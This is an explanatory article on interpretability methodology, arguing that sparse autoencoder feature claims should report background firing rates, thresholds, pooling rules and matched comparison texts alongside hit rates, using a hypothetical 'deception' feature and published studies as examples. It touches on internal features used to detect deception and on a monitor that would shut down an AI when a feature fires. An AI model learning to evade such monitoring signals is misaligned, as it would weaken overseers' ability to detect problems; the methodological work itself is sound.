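# Reporting how often a claimed feature fires on random inputs as well as on its target

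## What a feature's hit rate says and what it leaves out

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Researchers search these activations for features, which are quantities that rise when, for example, a text mentions a certain bridge, contains a coding error or is meant to deceive. The evidence for a feature often includes its hit rate, the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the feature. A hit rate means little unless the reader also knows how often the feature is active on inputs that lack the concept.

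### From activations to a named feature

Single neurons are the obvious place to look, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They looked instead for directions in the space of activations, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, and found them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum:

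x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and each f is a number, zero or above, that measures how active the feature is on that token. Training penalizes the SAE for an inaccurate sum and for high total feature activity, so most f's are zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

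To build a probe, a researcher labels texts as containing a concept or not, then trains a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations. The researcher chooses the probe's concept at the start, whereas an SAE feature comes with only an index number, and somebody has to work out what it stands for.

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and naming what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with examples from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, and their catalogue includes features for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. A careful researcher then gathers new texts of the named kind and counts how many make the feature fire, meaning that its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero.

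That second step matters because the strongest texts are selected from those on which the feature fires. A feature named "harmful requests" might respond to two or three sorts of harmful request and miss all the others, and its top 20 texts would look just as convincing. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common this is. For each feature, they took 15 snippets on which it fires, had a language model write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the feature fire. Among 1,347 features with high scores on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the failures. Human raters, who did not know which texts were generated, judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real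 examples, compared with 83% of additional real examples.

Most features in that study did well, and a measured hit rate is clearly better than a page of hand-picked examples. But a full comparison also requires the rate at which the feature fires on ordinary text. Tian and colleagues recorded both rates for 2,061 features and found a correlation of −0.06, so knowing one is almost no help in guessing the other.

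### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds an SAE feature and names it "deception" because the texts that activate it most strongly all involve someone misleading someone else. When she runs prompts through the model, the feature fires on 82 of 100 deceptive prompts and on 30 of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that none of the 1,000 random prompts is deceptive.

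| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 82 | 30 | 112 |
| Feature does not fire | 18 | 970 | 988 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Five quantities come out of these cells.

| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | firings on inputs with the concept ÷ all inputs with the concept | 82/100 = 82% |
| Background rate | firings on comparison inputs ÷ all comparison inputs | 30/1,000 = 3% |
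| Likelihood ratio | hit rate ÷ background rate | 82/3 ≈ 27 |
| Precision | firings on inputs with the concept ÷ all firings | 82/112 ≈ 73% |
| Prevalence | inputs with the concept ÷ all inputs | 100/1,100 ≈ 9% |

The hit rate and the background rate each use counts from only one column, so they do not depend on how many prompts of each kind the researcher ran, but precision and prevalence do. If she had run 10,000 random prompts and the feature had fired on the same 3%, precision would have dropped to 82/382, or 21%, with no change in the feature. Precision is useful in practice only when the mix of inputs in the test resembles the mix in the setting where someone will use the feature.

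The likelihood ratio measures how much a firing should change an observer's opinion. Here, a firing multiplies the prior odds that a prompt is deceptive by 27. If the hit rate stays at 82%, this multiplier depends only on the background rate.

| Background rate | Likelihood ratio | What the researcher can fairly claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 27 | The feature fires on most deceptive prompts and on few others |
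| 40% | about 2 | The feature fires twice as often on deceptive prompts as on others |
| 80% | about 1 | The feature fires on most prompts, deceptive or otherwise |

"Fires on 82% of deceptive prompts" is true in every row. In the last row, the count doesn't support the name "deception" at all, and "active on most text" would describe the feature better.

Conversely, a feature that fires on only 8% of deceptive prompts and 0.1% of random ones has a likelihood ratio of 80, so a single firing is better evidence of deception than a firing of the 82% feature. It would still make a bad alarm, because it misses 92% of deceptive prompts. Reports should therefore give both rates together, with their margins of error, rather than the ratio alone.

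Training pushes most SAE features to zero most of the time, so the typical feature avoids the problem in the last row. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which measured firing frequencies over many SAEs, found that 0.02–0.04% of features in the typical SAE fire on more than 90% of inputs, and in the worst SAE 10.18% do. Features that fire on most inputs also appear in reported results. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) used a statistical filter against false discoveries to pick out features that predict the sentiment of a text, and its top-ranked feature is active on 74% of all inputs. If half of the texts are positive, a feature with that overall rate must fire on at least 48% of the negative ones, even if it fires on every positive one. Its likelihood ratio as a yes-or-no signal therefore cannot exceed about 2.1, though the strength of the activation may carry more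 information.

Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script that is at the other extreme. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data (the prevalence) and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active (the precision). Together these figures determine the likelihood ratio. The odds that a token is Arabic rise from about 1:770 overall to about 4:1 when the feature is active, a factor of roughly 3,300. High precision on a rare concept is therefore strong evidence of a low background rate, while an equally high hit rate would not be.

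### Names that shift between papers

Some writers use "base rate" for how often a feature fires on inputs in general (the background rate), and others use it for how often the concept occurs (the prevalence). *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known concepts, gives every concept a "base firing probability". This sounds like the background rate of an SAE feature, but it is how often the concept itself occurs in the data. The two rates can differ greatly. For example, the invented deception feature has a background rate of 3% whether deceptive prompts make up a tenth of the model's traffic or one prompt in a million.

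Other terms also vary between papers. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for what the table above calls precision, and "sensitivity" for the hit rate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity instead of the other way round, so its "recall" is what the table calls precision and its "precision" is the hit rate. A reader can tell which rate any of these terms refers to by checking the denominator.

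### Other inputs or other features

A baseline can test whether the deception feature fires more often on deceptive prompts than on other prompts, or whether it is unusual among the SAE's features in doing so. For the first question, the researcher runs the same feature on different inputs, here the 1,000 random prompts. For the second, she keeps the deceptive prompts and counts how many of the SAE's other features fire on 82 or more of them.

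Whether a feature prefers deceptive prompts and whether it stands out from other features are separate questions. Suppose 300 other features also fire on at least 82 of the 100 deceptive prompts and rarely on random ones, perhaps because only the deceptive prompts are short stories with dialogue. The feature does then prefer the deceptive prompts, but it is doubtful that it should be named for deception. Or suppose the feature fires on 80% of all prompts while the other features hardly fire at all. Its hit rate would stand out from every other feature's in the SAE, even though it has almost no preference for deception. Comparison features should therefore also fire about as often overall as the one under study. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which looked for features with no counterpart in a reference SAE, found that a comparison matched on firing rate explained a substantial part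 of the apparent novelty.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) scored SAE features, plain neurons and random directions on passages written to fit each one's name. These scores did not separate the three groups, because neurons and random directions are active on almost any text. They still scored 36–66% on passages written for some other feature's name, while SAE features scored 2–4%.

### An earlier case: "object detectors" in image networks

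The problem is older than SAEs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that image networks trained only to classify scenes had developed units that detect objects. They called a unit a detector if raters gave the same label to more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined an approximation of that standard in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly.

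Of the 60 images that most strongly activate one AlexNet unit, 59 show a monarch butterfly, so precision at that threshold is 98%. But the collection holds 1,241 monarchs, so the hit rate is only 5%. With the threshold at zero, the unit fires on 94% of the monarchs and, by Gale and colleagues' counts, on about 17% of the other photographs. The likelihood ratio is then between 5 and 6, and precision falls to about 1% because monarchs are so rare in the collection.

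Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate above 99% at the threshold that best separates monarchs from the rest. This is the share of firings that were not monarchs (one minus precision), not the background rate, and it is high mostly because monarchs are rare. They also report that the hit rate exceeded the background rate by 82 percentage points at this threshold, so the background rate was at most 18%.

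Gale and colleagues' figures for buses need no such correction. Another method, Network Dissection, had labeled 49 units in three network variants as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues ran 300 bus images and 99,700 others through these networks and counted activations above zero. The units were active on 94–100% of the bus images and 22–97% of the others, giving likelihood ratios from about 1 at worst to about 4 at best. Zero is a low threshold, and the units did respond more strongly to buses. One averaged 132 on buses and 16 on everything else, so a higher threshold would separate the two groups better. The results are evidence against the label "bus detector", but they don't rule out that the units carry some information about buses, which Gale and colleagues accept.

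They also concede that what counts as a "detector" depends partly on how the word is defined. One lenient standard they consider requires a unit to respond to most images of its category, and to respond to them more often than to other images. With its threshold at zero, the butterfly unit meets this standard if "more often" compares rates (94% against 17%), but falls far short if it compares counts (1,169 monarchs against some 120,000 other photographs).

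Later work has unevenly adopted the idea of treating a feature as a classifier with two kinds of error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score every SAE feature in their benchmark this way. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade how well about 1,000 firings of each of four features fit the feature's name, which bears on precision. They wrote that they had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires on matching text. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed the methods of 19 studies and found that showing raters the strongest inputs was still perhaps the most common check. They also tested 18 metrics on deliberately damaged labels, either deleting half of the concept's labels or adding as many false ones, to see whether the scores dropped. Scores based only on the strongest inputs never dropped when false labels were added. For example, a neuron that fires on dogs and cats gets a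 perfect score for both "pet" and "animal", because the check leaves out the bears and flamingos on which it doesn't fire. Five metrics passed both tests, including correlation and the F1 score, an average of precision and hit rate. All five use inputs beyond the strongest, but none is itself a background rate, and a reader cannot work one out from an F1 score alone.

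## Deciding what counts as a firing

A feature has a separate activation on every token, so a 400-token prompt yields 400 numbers. To report that a deception feature fires on 82 of 100 prompts, a researcher has to reduce each prompt's activations to a yes or a no. She decides whether to count tokens, turns or whole prompts, how to combine the activations within each one, which tokens to ignore, and how high the result must be to count as a firing. Any of these decisions can change the firing rates on both target and random inputs by tens of percentage points.

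### Units, pooling and excluded tokens

Counting tokens works well when a single token can show the concept, as with Arabic script. Deception usually takes a passage to show, so counting whole prompts makes more sense, or, in a conversation, counting turns (single messages from the user or the model). The researcher then needs a pooling rule, which reduces the activations within each prompt or turn to one number, usually their maximum or mean.

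With a threshold of zero, the maximum and mean rules always agree, because SAE activations are never negative and the mean is therefore above zero whenever any activation is. At higher thresholds, they can disagree. If the feature reaches 10 on five tokens of a 500-token prompt and stays at zero on the rest, its maximum is 10 and its mean is 0.1. With a threshold of 1, the prompt counts as a firing under the maximum rule but not under the mean rule.

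In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) compared two pooling rules on 2,000 chat turns. They listed each turn's top features by maximum activation and by summed activation, which ranks features within a turn in the same order as the mean. Using the features' descriptions, a language model picked the right turn from ten candidates 95.0% of the time with maximum pooling and 87.0% with summing. Der and colleagues attribute this difference to maximum pooling selecting features for particular words, which identify a text well. By eye, they found summing far better at selecting features for broad characteristics such as topic or tone, though their formal tests of this gave mixed results.

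Some tokens can cause firings that have nothing to do with the text. Many models put a special marker at the start of every input, and chat models wrap each message in template tokens that show who is speaking. If a feature fires on the start marker, it counts as firing on every prompt under maximum pooling, so both rates are 100%. Template tokens can distort the comparison more when only one set of prompts has them. If the deceptive prompts are chat transcripts and the random prompts are web pages, a feature that fires only on the marker that opens a user's turn would have a hit rate of 100% and a background rate of 0%.

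A feature's strongest examples may not clearly show that it responds to the dialogue format. Templeton and colleagues give this warning about their own examples, which they drew from two public datasets that contain none of the human-and-assistant dialogue on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude. It is safest to give the random and target inputs the same format and drop the same tokens from both. Dropping tokens may lose useful information, because models sometimes store information about a passage at its end. Der and colleagues cite evidence that the activations at a period summarize the preceding sentence, and the markers that close a message could play a similar role.

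### Longer texts have more chances to fire

Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, independently of one another. The chance that it fires at least once in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, this is about 5% in 50 tokens, 39% in 500 and 63% in 1,000.

Suppose that the deceptive prompts are transcripts of 1,000 tokens and the random prompts are questions of 50 tokens. A feature unrelated to deception that fires on 0.1% of tokens in both sets would have a hit rate of 63% and a background rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio would be about 13, entirely because the deceptive prompts are longer. This mistake is easy to make, since examples of deception tend to need a story or a long exchange and ordinary prompts are often short.

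Real firings are rarely independent. A feature for a topic tends to fire repeatedly where the topic comes up and nowhere else. The effect on the false contrast depends on the kind of clustering. The following table shows this for three features that all fire on 0.1% of tokens.

| Where the firings fall | Rate in 50-token prompts | Rate in 1,000-token prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4.9% | 63% | 13 |
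| In runs of ten tokens that start at random | 0.6% | 9.6% | 16 |
| On a tenth of the tokens in 1% of prompts, and never in other prompts | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1 |

When firings come in short runs, both rates are much lower, but the ratio between them is as misleading as before. Prompt length stops mattering only when the firings are concentrated in a few whole prompts. A researcher can check which case applies by cutting her random texts into pieces of 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens and measuring the firing rate at each length. If the rate climbs steeply with length, she needs random prompts as long as her target prompts.

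Under mean pooling with a threshold above zero, long target prompts can instead make the hit rate look too low. A burst of activation that puts the mean of a 50-token prompt over the threshold has only a twentieth of the effect on the mean of a 1,000-token prompt.

### Autoencoders that treat a turn as one unit

Der and colleagues' main proposal is to change the unit before training the SAE, which makes pooling features unnecessary. They average the model's activations over all the tokens in a turn and train the SAE to reconstruct that average, so each feature has one activation per turn. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which announced the work, describes the saving as one set of active features for the whole turn, where an ordinary SAE has one for every token.

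They trained both kinds of SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using 266 million tokens from about 1.58 million turns, or about 170 tokens per turn. With 128 active features per token, an ordinary SAE produces more than 21,000 feature activations for an average turn, compared with 128 from the turn-averaged SAE.

Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single tokens and keeps what persists through the turn. In one example, the model claims that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (it is 88). The top features of the ordinary SAE concern digits and numerical reasoning, while those of the turn-averaged SAE include one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. Der and colleagues chose such examples by hand for their contrast. In a blind comparison on 2,000 turns, a language model judged the turn-averaged list more complete than the max-pooled one 79.7%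 of the time. But on the test of picking one turn out of ten, the turn-averaged features scored only 73.9%, well below ordinary features pooled either way. Their descriptions cover a turn more fully but also fit other turns more often. These tests judge whole lists of descriptions, so they don't measure how often any one feature fires on turns that lack its concept. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in these updates as preliminary.

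Averaging a feature's activation over each turn means it no longer gets more chances to fire in a long turn than in a short one. Length still matters, because a single deceptive sentence in a long, otherwise honest message contributes little to the average.

Feeding turn averages to an ordinary SAE doesn't give the same benefit. Der and colleagues measured the squared error of each SAE's output as a fraction of the squared size of its input, so 0 is perfect and an output of all zeros would score 1. The ordinary SAE scored 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on turn averages. The turn-averaged SAE scored 0.097 on turn averages and 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than an output of all zeros. Researchers therefore need to compare a per-turn hit rate from either kind of SAE with a per-turn background rate from the same SAE.

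### How high the threshold should be

Suppose the researcher recounts the firings on her deceptive and random prompts under three thresholds, using maximum pooling each time. Her original counts, 82 and 30, came from a threshold of 1.

| Threshold | Deceptive prompts that fire | Random prompts that fire | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 of 100 | 410 of 1,000 | about 2.4 |
| 1 | 82 of 100 | 30 of 1,000 | about 27 |
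| 3 | 40 of 100 | 4 of 1,000 | 100 |

All three rows describe the same feature on the same prompts. Zero is a natural default threshold for an SAE because it separates active from inactive, but it counts the faintest activation the same as the strongest. A fixed threshold above zero avoids that, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the feature's usual range, so researchers often express it as a share of the feature's maximum.

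The threshold can also be a percentile of the activations on random prompts, as in the flags that some developers describe in system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models). Setting it at the 97th percentile fixes the background rate at about 3%, so the hit rate is the only result. Because the threshold was fitted to those prompts, a fresh batch of random prompts gives a fairer check of the background rate.

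A feature's meaning can change with how strongly it fires. Templeton and colleagues graded the firings of four features, including one named for the Golden Gate Bridge. A program can check whether each token belongs to Arabic script, but no such check exists for references to a bridge, so they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade firings from the SAE's training data. A grade of 3 meant that the feature cleanly identified the text that activated it, 2 that it was loosely related, 1 that it was only vaguely related or related to something elsewhere in the passage, and 0 that it was irrelevant.

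They then plotted the grades against activation strength. Essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. The feature activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this pattern. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence, or the feature may respond most to central examples and less to related ideas. The SAE may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the feature's name may be slightly wrong. They are not very concerned about the weakest activations, because strong ones have the most effect on the model's behavior. They also report that setting small activations to zero can improve the grades without making the SAE much less accurate.

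A 2024 forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that this ignores most of the feature's firings when naming it. The critic argues that, by the study's own grades, a typical firing is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic also estimates, by eye from the published graph, that the strong activations that fit the name are under 10% of the total. Another objection is to how the study displays examples. Templeton and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum into bands of equal width and showed random samples from each, so a band with a handful of firings gets as much space as one with thousands. The critic suggests printing each band's share of all firings beside it.

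A commenter agreed that a feature is more than its strongest examples but replied that strength should count. Removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, so the commenter proposed dividing the summed activation on bridge text by the summed activation on all text. Suppose 80 of 1,000 firings are about the bridge and average 0.7 of the maximum, while the other 920 are about other things and average 0.05. Only 8% of the firings fit the name, but they account for 56 of the 102 units of summed activation, or 55%. The critic suggested treating the feature as switched off below about 50% of its maximum, in which case nearly every remaining firing might fit.

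The study and the critique are compatible. The name fits the feature well if only activations above a high threshold count as firing, and badly if any activation above zero counts, so a claim about "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" should state the threshold. Raising the threshold also has a drawback, which the critic illustrates with a feature for errors in code. If an operator shut down an AI system whenever this feature fired, a low threshold would cause constant false alarms and a high one would miss real errors.

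The grades and the weighted share both start from firings, so neither is a hit rate or a background rate. As a basic check on hits, Templeton and colleagues ran the model on the first sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in several languages, and in every example they show, the feature had the highest average activation of any feature. For a larger test, the critic proposes searching a corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activations on it. This would give a hit rate at every threshold, at least for the most obvious references, and the same plot for random tokens would give the background rates.

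### Features that fire almost everywhere

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted the 12,288 features of an SAE for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by how often they were active in a sample of a million activation vectors. On average, 24 features were active on at least half of the vectors. The SAE allows at most 128 features to be active at once, so these 24 take up at least 12 of those 128 places on average.

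A feature like this fires somewhere in almost every prompt, whatever its label. With a threshold of zero and maximum pooling, its hit rate and background rate are both close to 100%. As with the bus units, a higher threshold may still separate the target inputs from the random ones.

A feature that fires on few tokens can still have a high background rate when the unit is a prompt. Huang and colleagues call a feature rare if it is active on 0.5–5% of vectors. If its firings were independent, a feature with a rate of 0.5% would fire at least once in 92% of 500-token prompts.

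### When a firing depends on other features

Huang and colleagues studied a TopK SAE, which scores every feature on each input, keeps the k highest scores, and sets the rest to zero. It also sets any negative scores among the top k to zero. A feature can therefore stop firing because other features' scores have risen, even if its own score hasn't changed.

Suppose the deception feature scores 2.0 on two prompts and k is 32. On a plain prompt, the 32nd-highest score among the other features is 1.5, so the deception feature fires. On a prompt full of names, dialogue and changes of topic, that score is 2.4, so the deception feature doesn't fire. Counting any activation above zero as a firing therefore means using a threshold that varies from input to input. If the target prompts are richer texts than the random ones, the two firing rates will differ for reasons that have nothing to do with deception.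 A researcher can check for this by recording the scores before the selection step.

To measure how often firings disappear when only the wording changes, Huang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase short texts, reviewed the paraphrases by hand, and counted how often a feature active on the original was also active on the paraphrase. To separate the effect of k from that of SAE size, they trained SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features at each of three values of k, three times per combination. Rare features stayed active on the paraphrase 64.5% of the time at k = 32, 59.1% at 64 and 49.7% at 128, while SAE size made a difference of only about two points. A higher k also made the SAE more accurate, so choosing an SAE by its accuracy could favor one with less stable rare features.

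The losses were concentrated near the cutoff. When Huang and colleagues sorted active features into eight groups by their distance above it, 94.1% of those in the nearest group dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. Some of this concentration occurs with any threshold. In JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a fixed cutoff for each feature during training, the drop rate was 61.8% for the nearest group and 1.5% for the farthest. A report could usefully state how many of its hits were only just above the cutoff.

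Some of the instability in these percentages may come from averaging. Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations into one vector before passing it to an SAE trained on single tokens, and Der and colleagues found that their own ordinary SAE was much less accurate on such averages. The percentages also depend on the texts and the model. The same GPT-2 SAEs kept 58.5% of their rare firings on one collection of paraphrases and 46.7% on a larger one, while the figure for a Qwen model never fell below 92%.

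Survival under paraphrase is a kind of hit rate, so it also needs a background rate. To measure one, Huang and colleagues compared each text with a paraphrase of a different text. Across all active features, 69% of firings survived a true paraphrase, and the reported gap of about 24 points implies that about 45% survived a mismatched one. Their training method for making features more stable raised survival under true paraphrase to 75.5%, but the gap grew by only one point, so survival under mismatched paraphrase rose almost as much. In a separate check on rare features, which the method targets, false positives on unrelated text stayed low.

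### Fixing the rule before seeing the target set

The researcher should choose the threshold, unit, pooling rule and excluded tokens before looking at activations on the target set, and apply them unchanged to both the target and random sets. Otherwise she can get almost any hit rate she wants. If she sets the threshold just below the 82nd-highest activation among her 100 deceptive prompts, the hit rate is 82% for any feature whose activations vary enough. If the feature has no connection to deception, its background rate at that threshold would also be about 82%.

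Taking the hit rate and the background rate from different thresholds is worse. In the table of three thresholds above, someone could combine the 97% hit rate in the first row with the 3% background rate in the second and report a likelihood ratio of 32, though no single threshold in the table gives both rates.

There is also a subtler form of tuning, in which the researcher applies the same threshold to both sets but chooses the one that separates them best. Even for a feature unrelated to the concept, some threshold will separate the two samples a little by luck. The standard theory of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples in just this way, gives the chance that the largest excess of hit rate over background rate is greater than d:

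P(excess > d) ≈ exp(−2Nd²), where N = nm/(n + m)

With 100 target prompts and 1,000 random prompts, a useless feature at its best threshold fires more often on the target prompts by 6.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 13 points one time in twenty. With only 20 target prompts, those figures rise to about 14 and 28. A feature that is zero on most prompts has fewer distinct thresholds to choose from, so this difference is smaller.

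Choosing the threshold with the highest likelihood ratio is riskier still. Even if the feature is useless, the strongest activation among the 1,100 prompts has a one-in-eleven chance of being on a deceptive prompt. A threshold just below that activation would then give one hit, no background firings and an infinite likelihood ratio.

A researcher who needs target prompts to choose a threshold can set some aside and measure the hit rate on the rest. She can also choose the threshold from random prompts alone, as the percentile rule does, because the hit rate can still come out low. Publishing both rates at many thresholds is also useful if she named the main threshold in advance.

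## Choosing the target set and the random set

Even with a fixed counting rule, the background rate depends on which texts the researcher uses for comparison, so it supports only claims about that kind of text. The deception feature fires on 3% of prompts from ordinary use, but it might fire on a third of all stories about money or love affairs, whether or not anyone in them lies.

### Five kinds of comparison text

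The table lists five kinds of comparison text, roughly from least to most demanding. The target set is the same 100 deceptive prompts in each case.

| Comparison text | Example for the deception feature | What a much lower firing rate on it supports |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Prompts drawn at random from ordinary use | The feature separates the target prompts from ordinary ones, for whatever reason |
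| Text matched in length, format and source | Other short stories with dialogue, from the same collection | Length, layout and origin do not explain the difference |
| Text on the same topic without the concept | Stories about used-car sales with an honest seller | The feature does not merely respond to the topic |
| Minimal pairs | The same story with one detail changed, so that the seller's claim is true | The feature responds to the detail that makes the story deceptive |
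| Unrelated text with the concept's typical words inserted | A recipe with "secret", "lie" and "pretend" added | The typical words are not enough to make the feature fire |

Suppose the feature fires on 3% of the general text, 11% of the matched text, 34% of the same-topic text, 61% of the minimal pairs and 55% of the recipes. With a hit rate of 82%, the likelihood ratios are 27, 7.5, 2.4, 1.3 and 1.5, respectively. "Deception" would then be a poor name for the feature, which seems to respond to talk of secrets and sales. It could still help pick deceptive stories out of ordinary traffic. Only the general text shows how often the feature would fire in everyday use, so a strict comparison set can't replace it.

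The target and random sets also have to match in how their texts were written. If a language model wrote the deceptive prompts and people wrote the random ones, a feature for machine-written prose would have a high hit rate and a low background rate, and could be mistaken for a deception feature. The researcher can avoid this by having the same model write both sets from instructions that differ only in the concept.

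With minimal pairs, it is better to count firings only from the first changed word onward. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations in the two versions are identical up to that word. If the feature fires on the shared opening, both versions count as firings under maximum pooling, even if the feature behaves differently afterwards.

The minimal-pair and inserted-word tests catch different mistakes. A feature for the word "lied" would pass the minimal-pair test if "lied" appeared only in the deceptive versions, but it would fail the inserted-word test on the recipes.

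### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on such text with activations on other text and keeping the features that differ most. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used inserted words to test this common method.

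Ma and colleagues first repeated this procedure. They took reasoning text from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written reasoning, and compared each with general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's maximum activation on each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

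d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) ÷ pooled standard deviation

They kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and dataset. These features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large difference by the usual conventions.

This comparison matches the sets for length but not for topic, source or format, so a feature for mathematical notation could rank as high as one for reasoning. In six combinations of model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for the two reasoning datasets.

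For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences on which it was most active in reasoning text, then inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text. They tried eight ways of doing this:

- three single tokens placed at the start, scattered through the text, substituted for random words, or added as a list with commas
- two two-token sequences, or one three-token sequence, at random positions
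- two-token or three-token sequences together with the words that usually come before them

They measured d again, this time between 500 texts with insertions and 500 without, and classified each feature by its largest d across the eight methods.

| Class | Largest d after insertion | Share of the top 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
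| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues emphasize that the first three classes together make up 45–90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations of the study's 22. In two older Gemma 2 models, these classes made up only 43–56%, and few of those features were in the top class.

The figure also includes some small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with insertions has a higher activation than a text without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect and 71% for a d of 0.8. Taking the best of eight methods favors large values, but with 500 texts in each group, a feature unaffected by the insertions would reach 0.2 by chance under at least one of the eight less than 1% of the time.

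A more serious gap is that Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts only with untouched ones. Any three stray words in a 64-token passage might disturb a feature, and a third set with randomly chosen words would measure that effect. In a different test in 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, put one of a feature's usual tokens among 19 random ones and counted how often the feature still fired. They found that a substantial share of features in the early layers of GPT-2 responded to the token whatever surrounded it.

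A shift in a feature's mean activation also isn't a measure of how often it fires. In one configuration, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the most effective insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertions closed nearly all of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertions closed only about a third of the gap in medians. The candidates were also already quite active on ordinary text before any insertion.

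Ma and colleagues then tested up to 20 of the context-dependent features in each main configuration, 248 in all, with counterexamples written by Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. The model received each feature's top tokens and examples and generated a hypothesis about what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote non-reasoning texts that fit the pattern and paraphrased the top reasoning texts to remove the pattern. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five texts of each kind per round, and stopped early once it had found three false positives and three misses.

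Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. Typical false positives sounded like reasoning but contained none, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay".

These results suggest that the features don't meet a strict definition, under which a reasoning feature must ignore superficial signs of reasoning and keep firing under any faithful paraphrase. They don't provide a background rate, because a search for exceptions shows that they exist, not how common they are. A feature that fires on only 1% of ordinary text could easily fail this test. It would help to run the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as the one for Arabic script. If that feature failed too, the test would be too strict to tell good features from bad ones.

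### When the words are part of the concept

Reasoning and its wording usually occur together, so a feature that responds to "wait" or "therefore" may still be meaningful. Models often write "wait" before revising a step, so within worked solutions such a feature may be a good sign of revision. Ma and colleagues accept this and also point out that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write the word more often and then recheck its answer, even if the feature carries no information about reasoning.

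The insertion test has a related weakness. "Therefore" at the start of a passage is some evidence of an argument, so a true reasoning feature might also activate more strongly when the word is inserted there. In the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the eight methods, placing words at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of features. A word detector would fire only on the inserted word, while a feature that tracks how likely reasoning is might stay active for a while and fade as the passage turned out to be a recipe. The maximum activation over the whole text hides this difference, so recording the activation on the inserted words separately from the rest would be useful.

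A more complete test varies the words and the concept independently. In the table below, three hypothetical features all fire on 82% of deceptive prompts and 3% of honest ones.

| Feature responds to | Deceptive, as written | Deceptive, typical words removed | Honest, typical words inserted | Honest, as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words | 82% | 6% | 80% | 3% |
| The deception | 82% | 78% | 7% | 3% |
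| Both | 82% | 45% | 40% | 3% |

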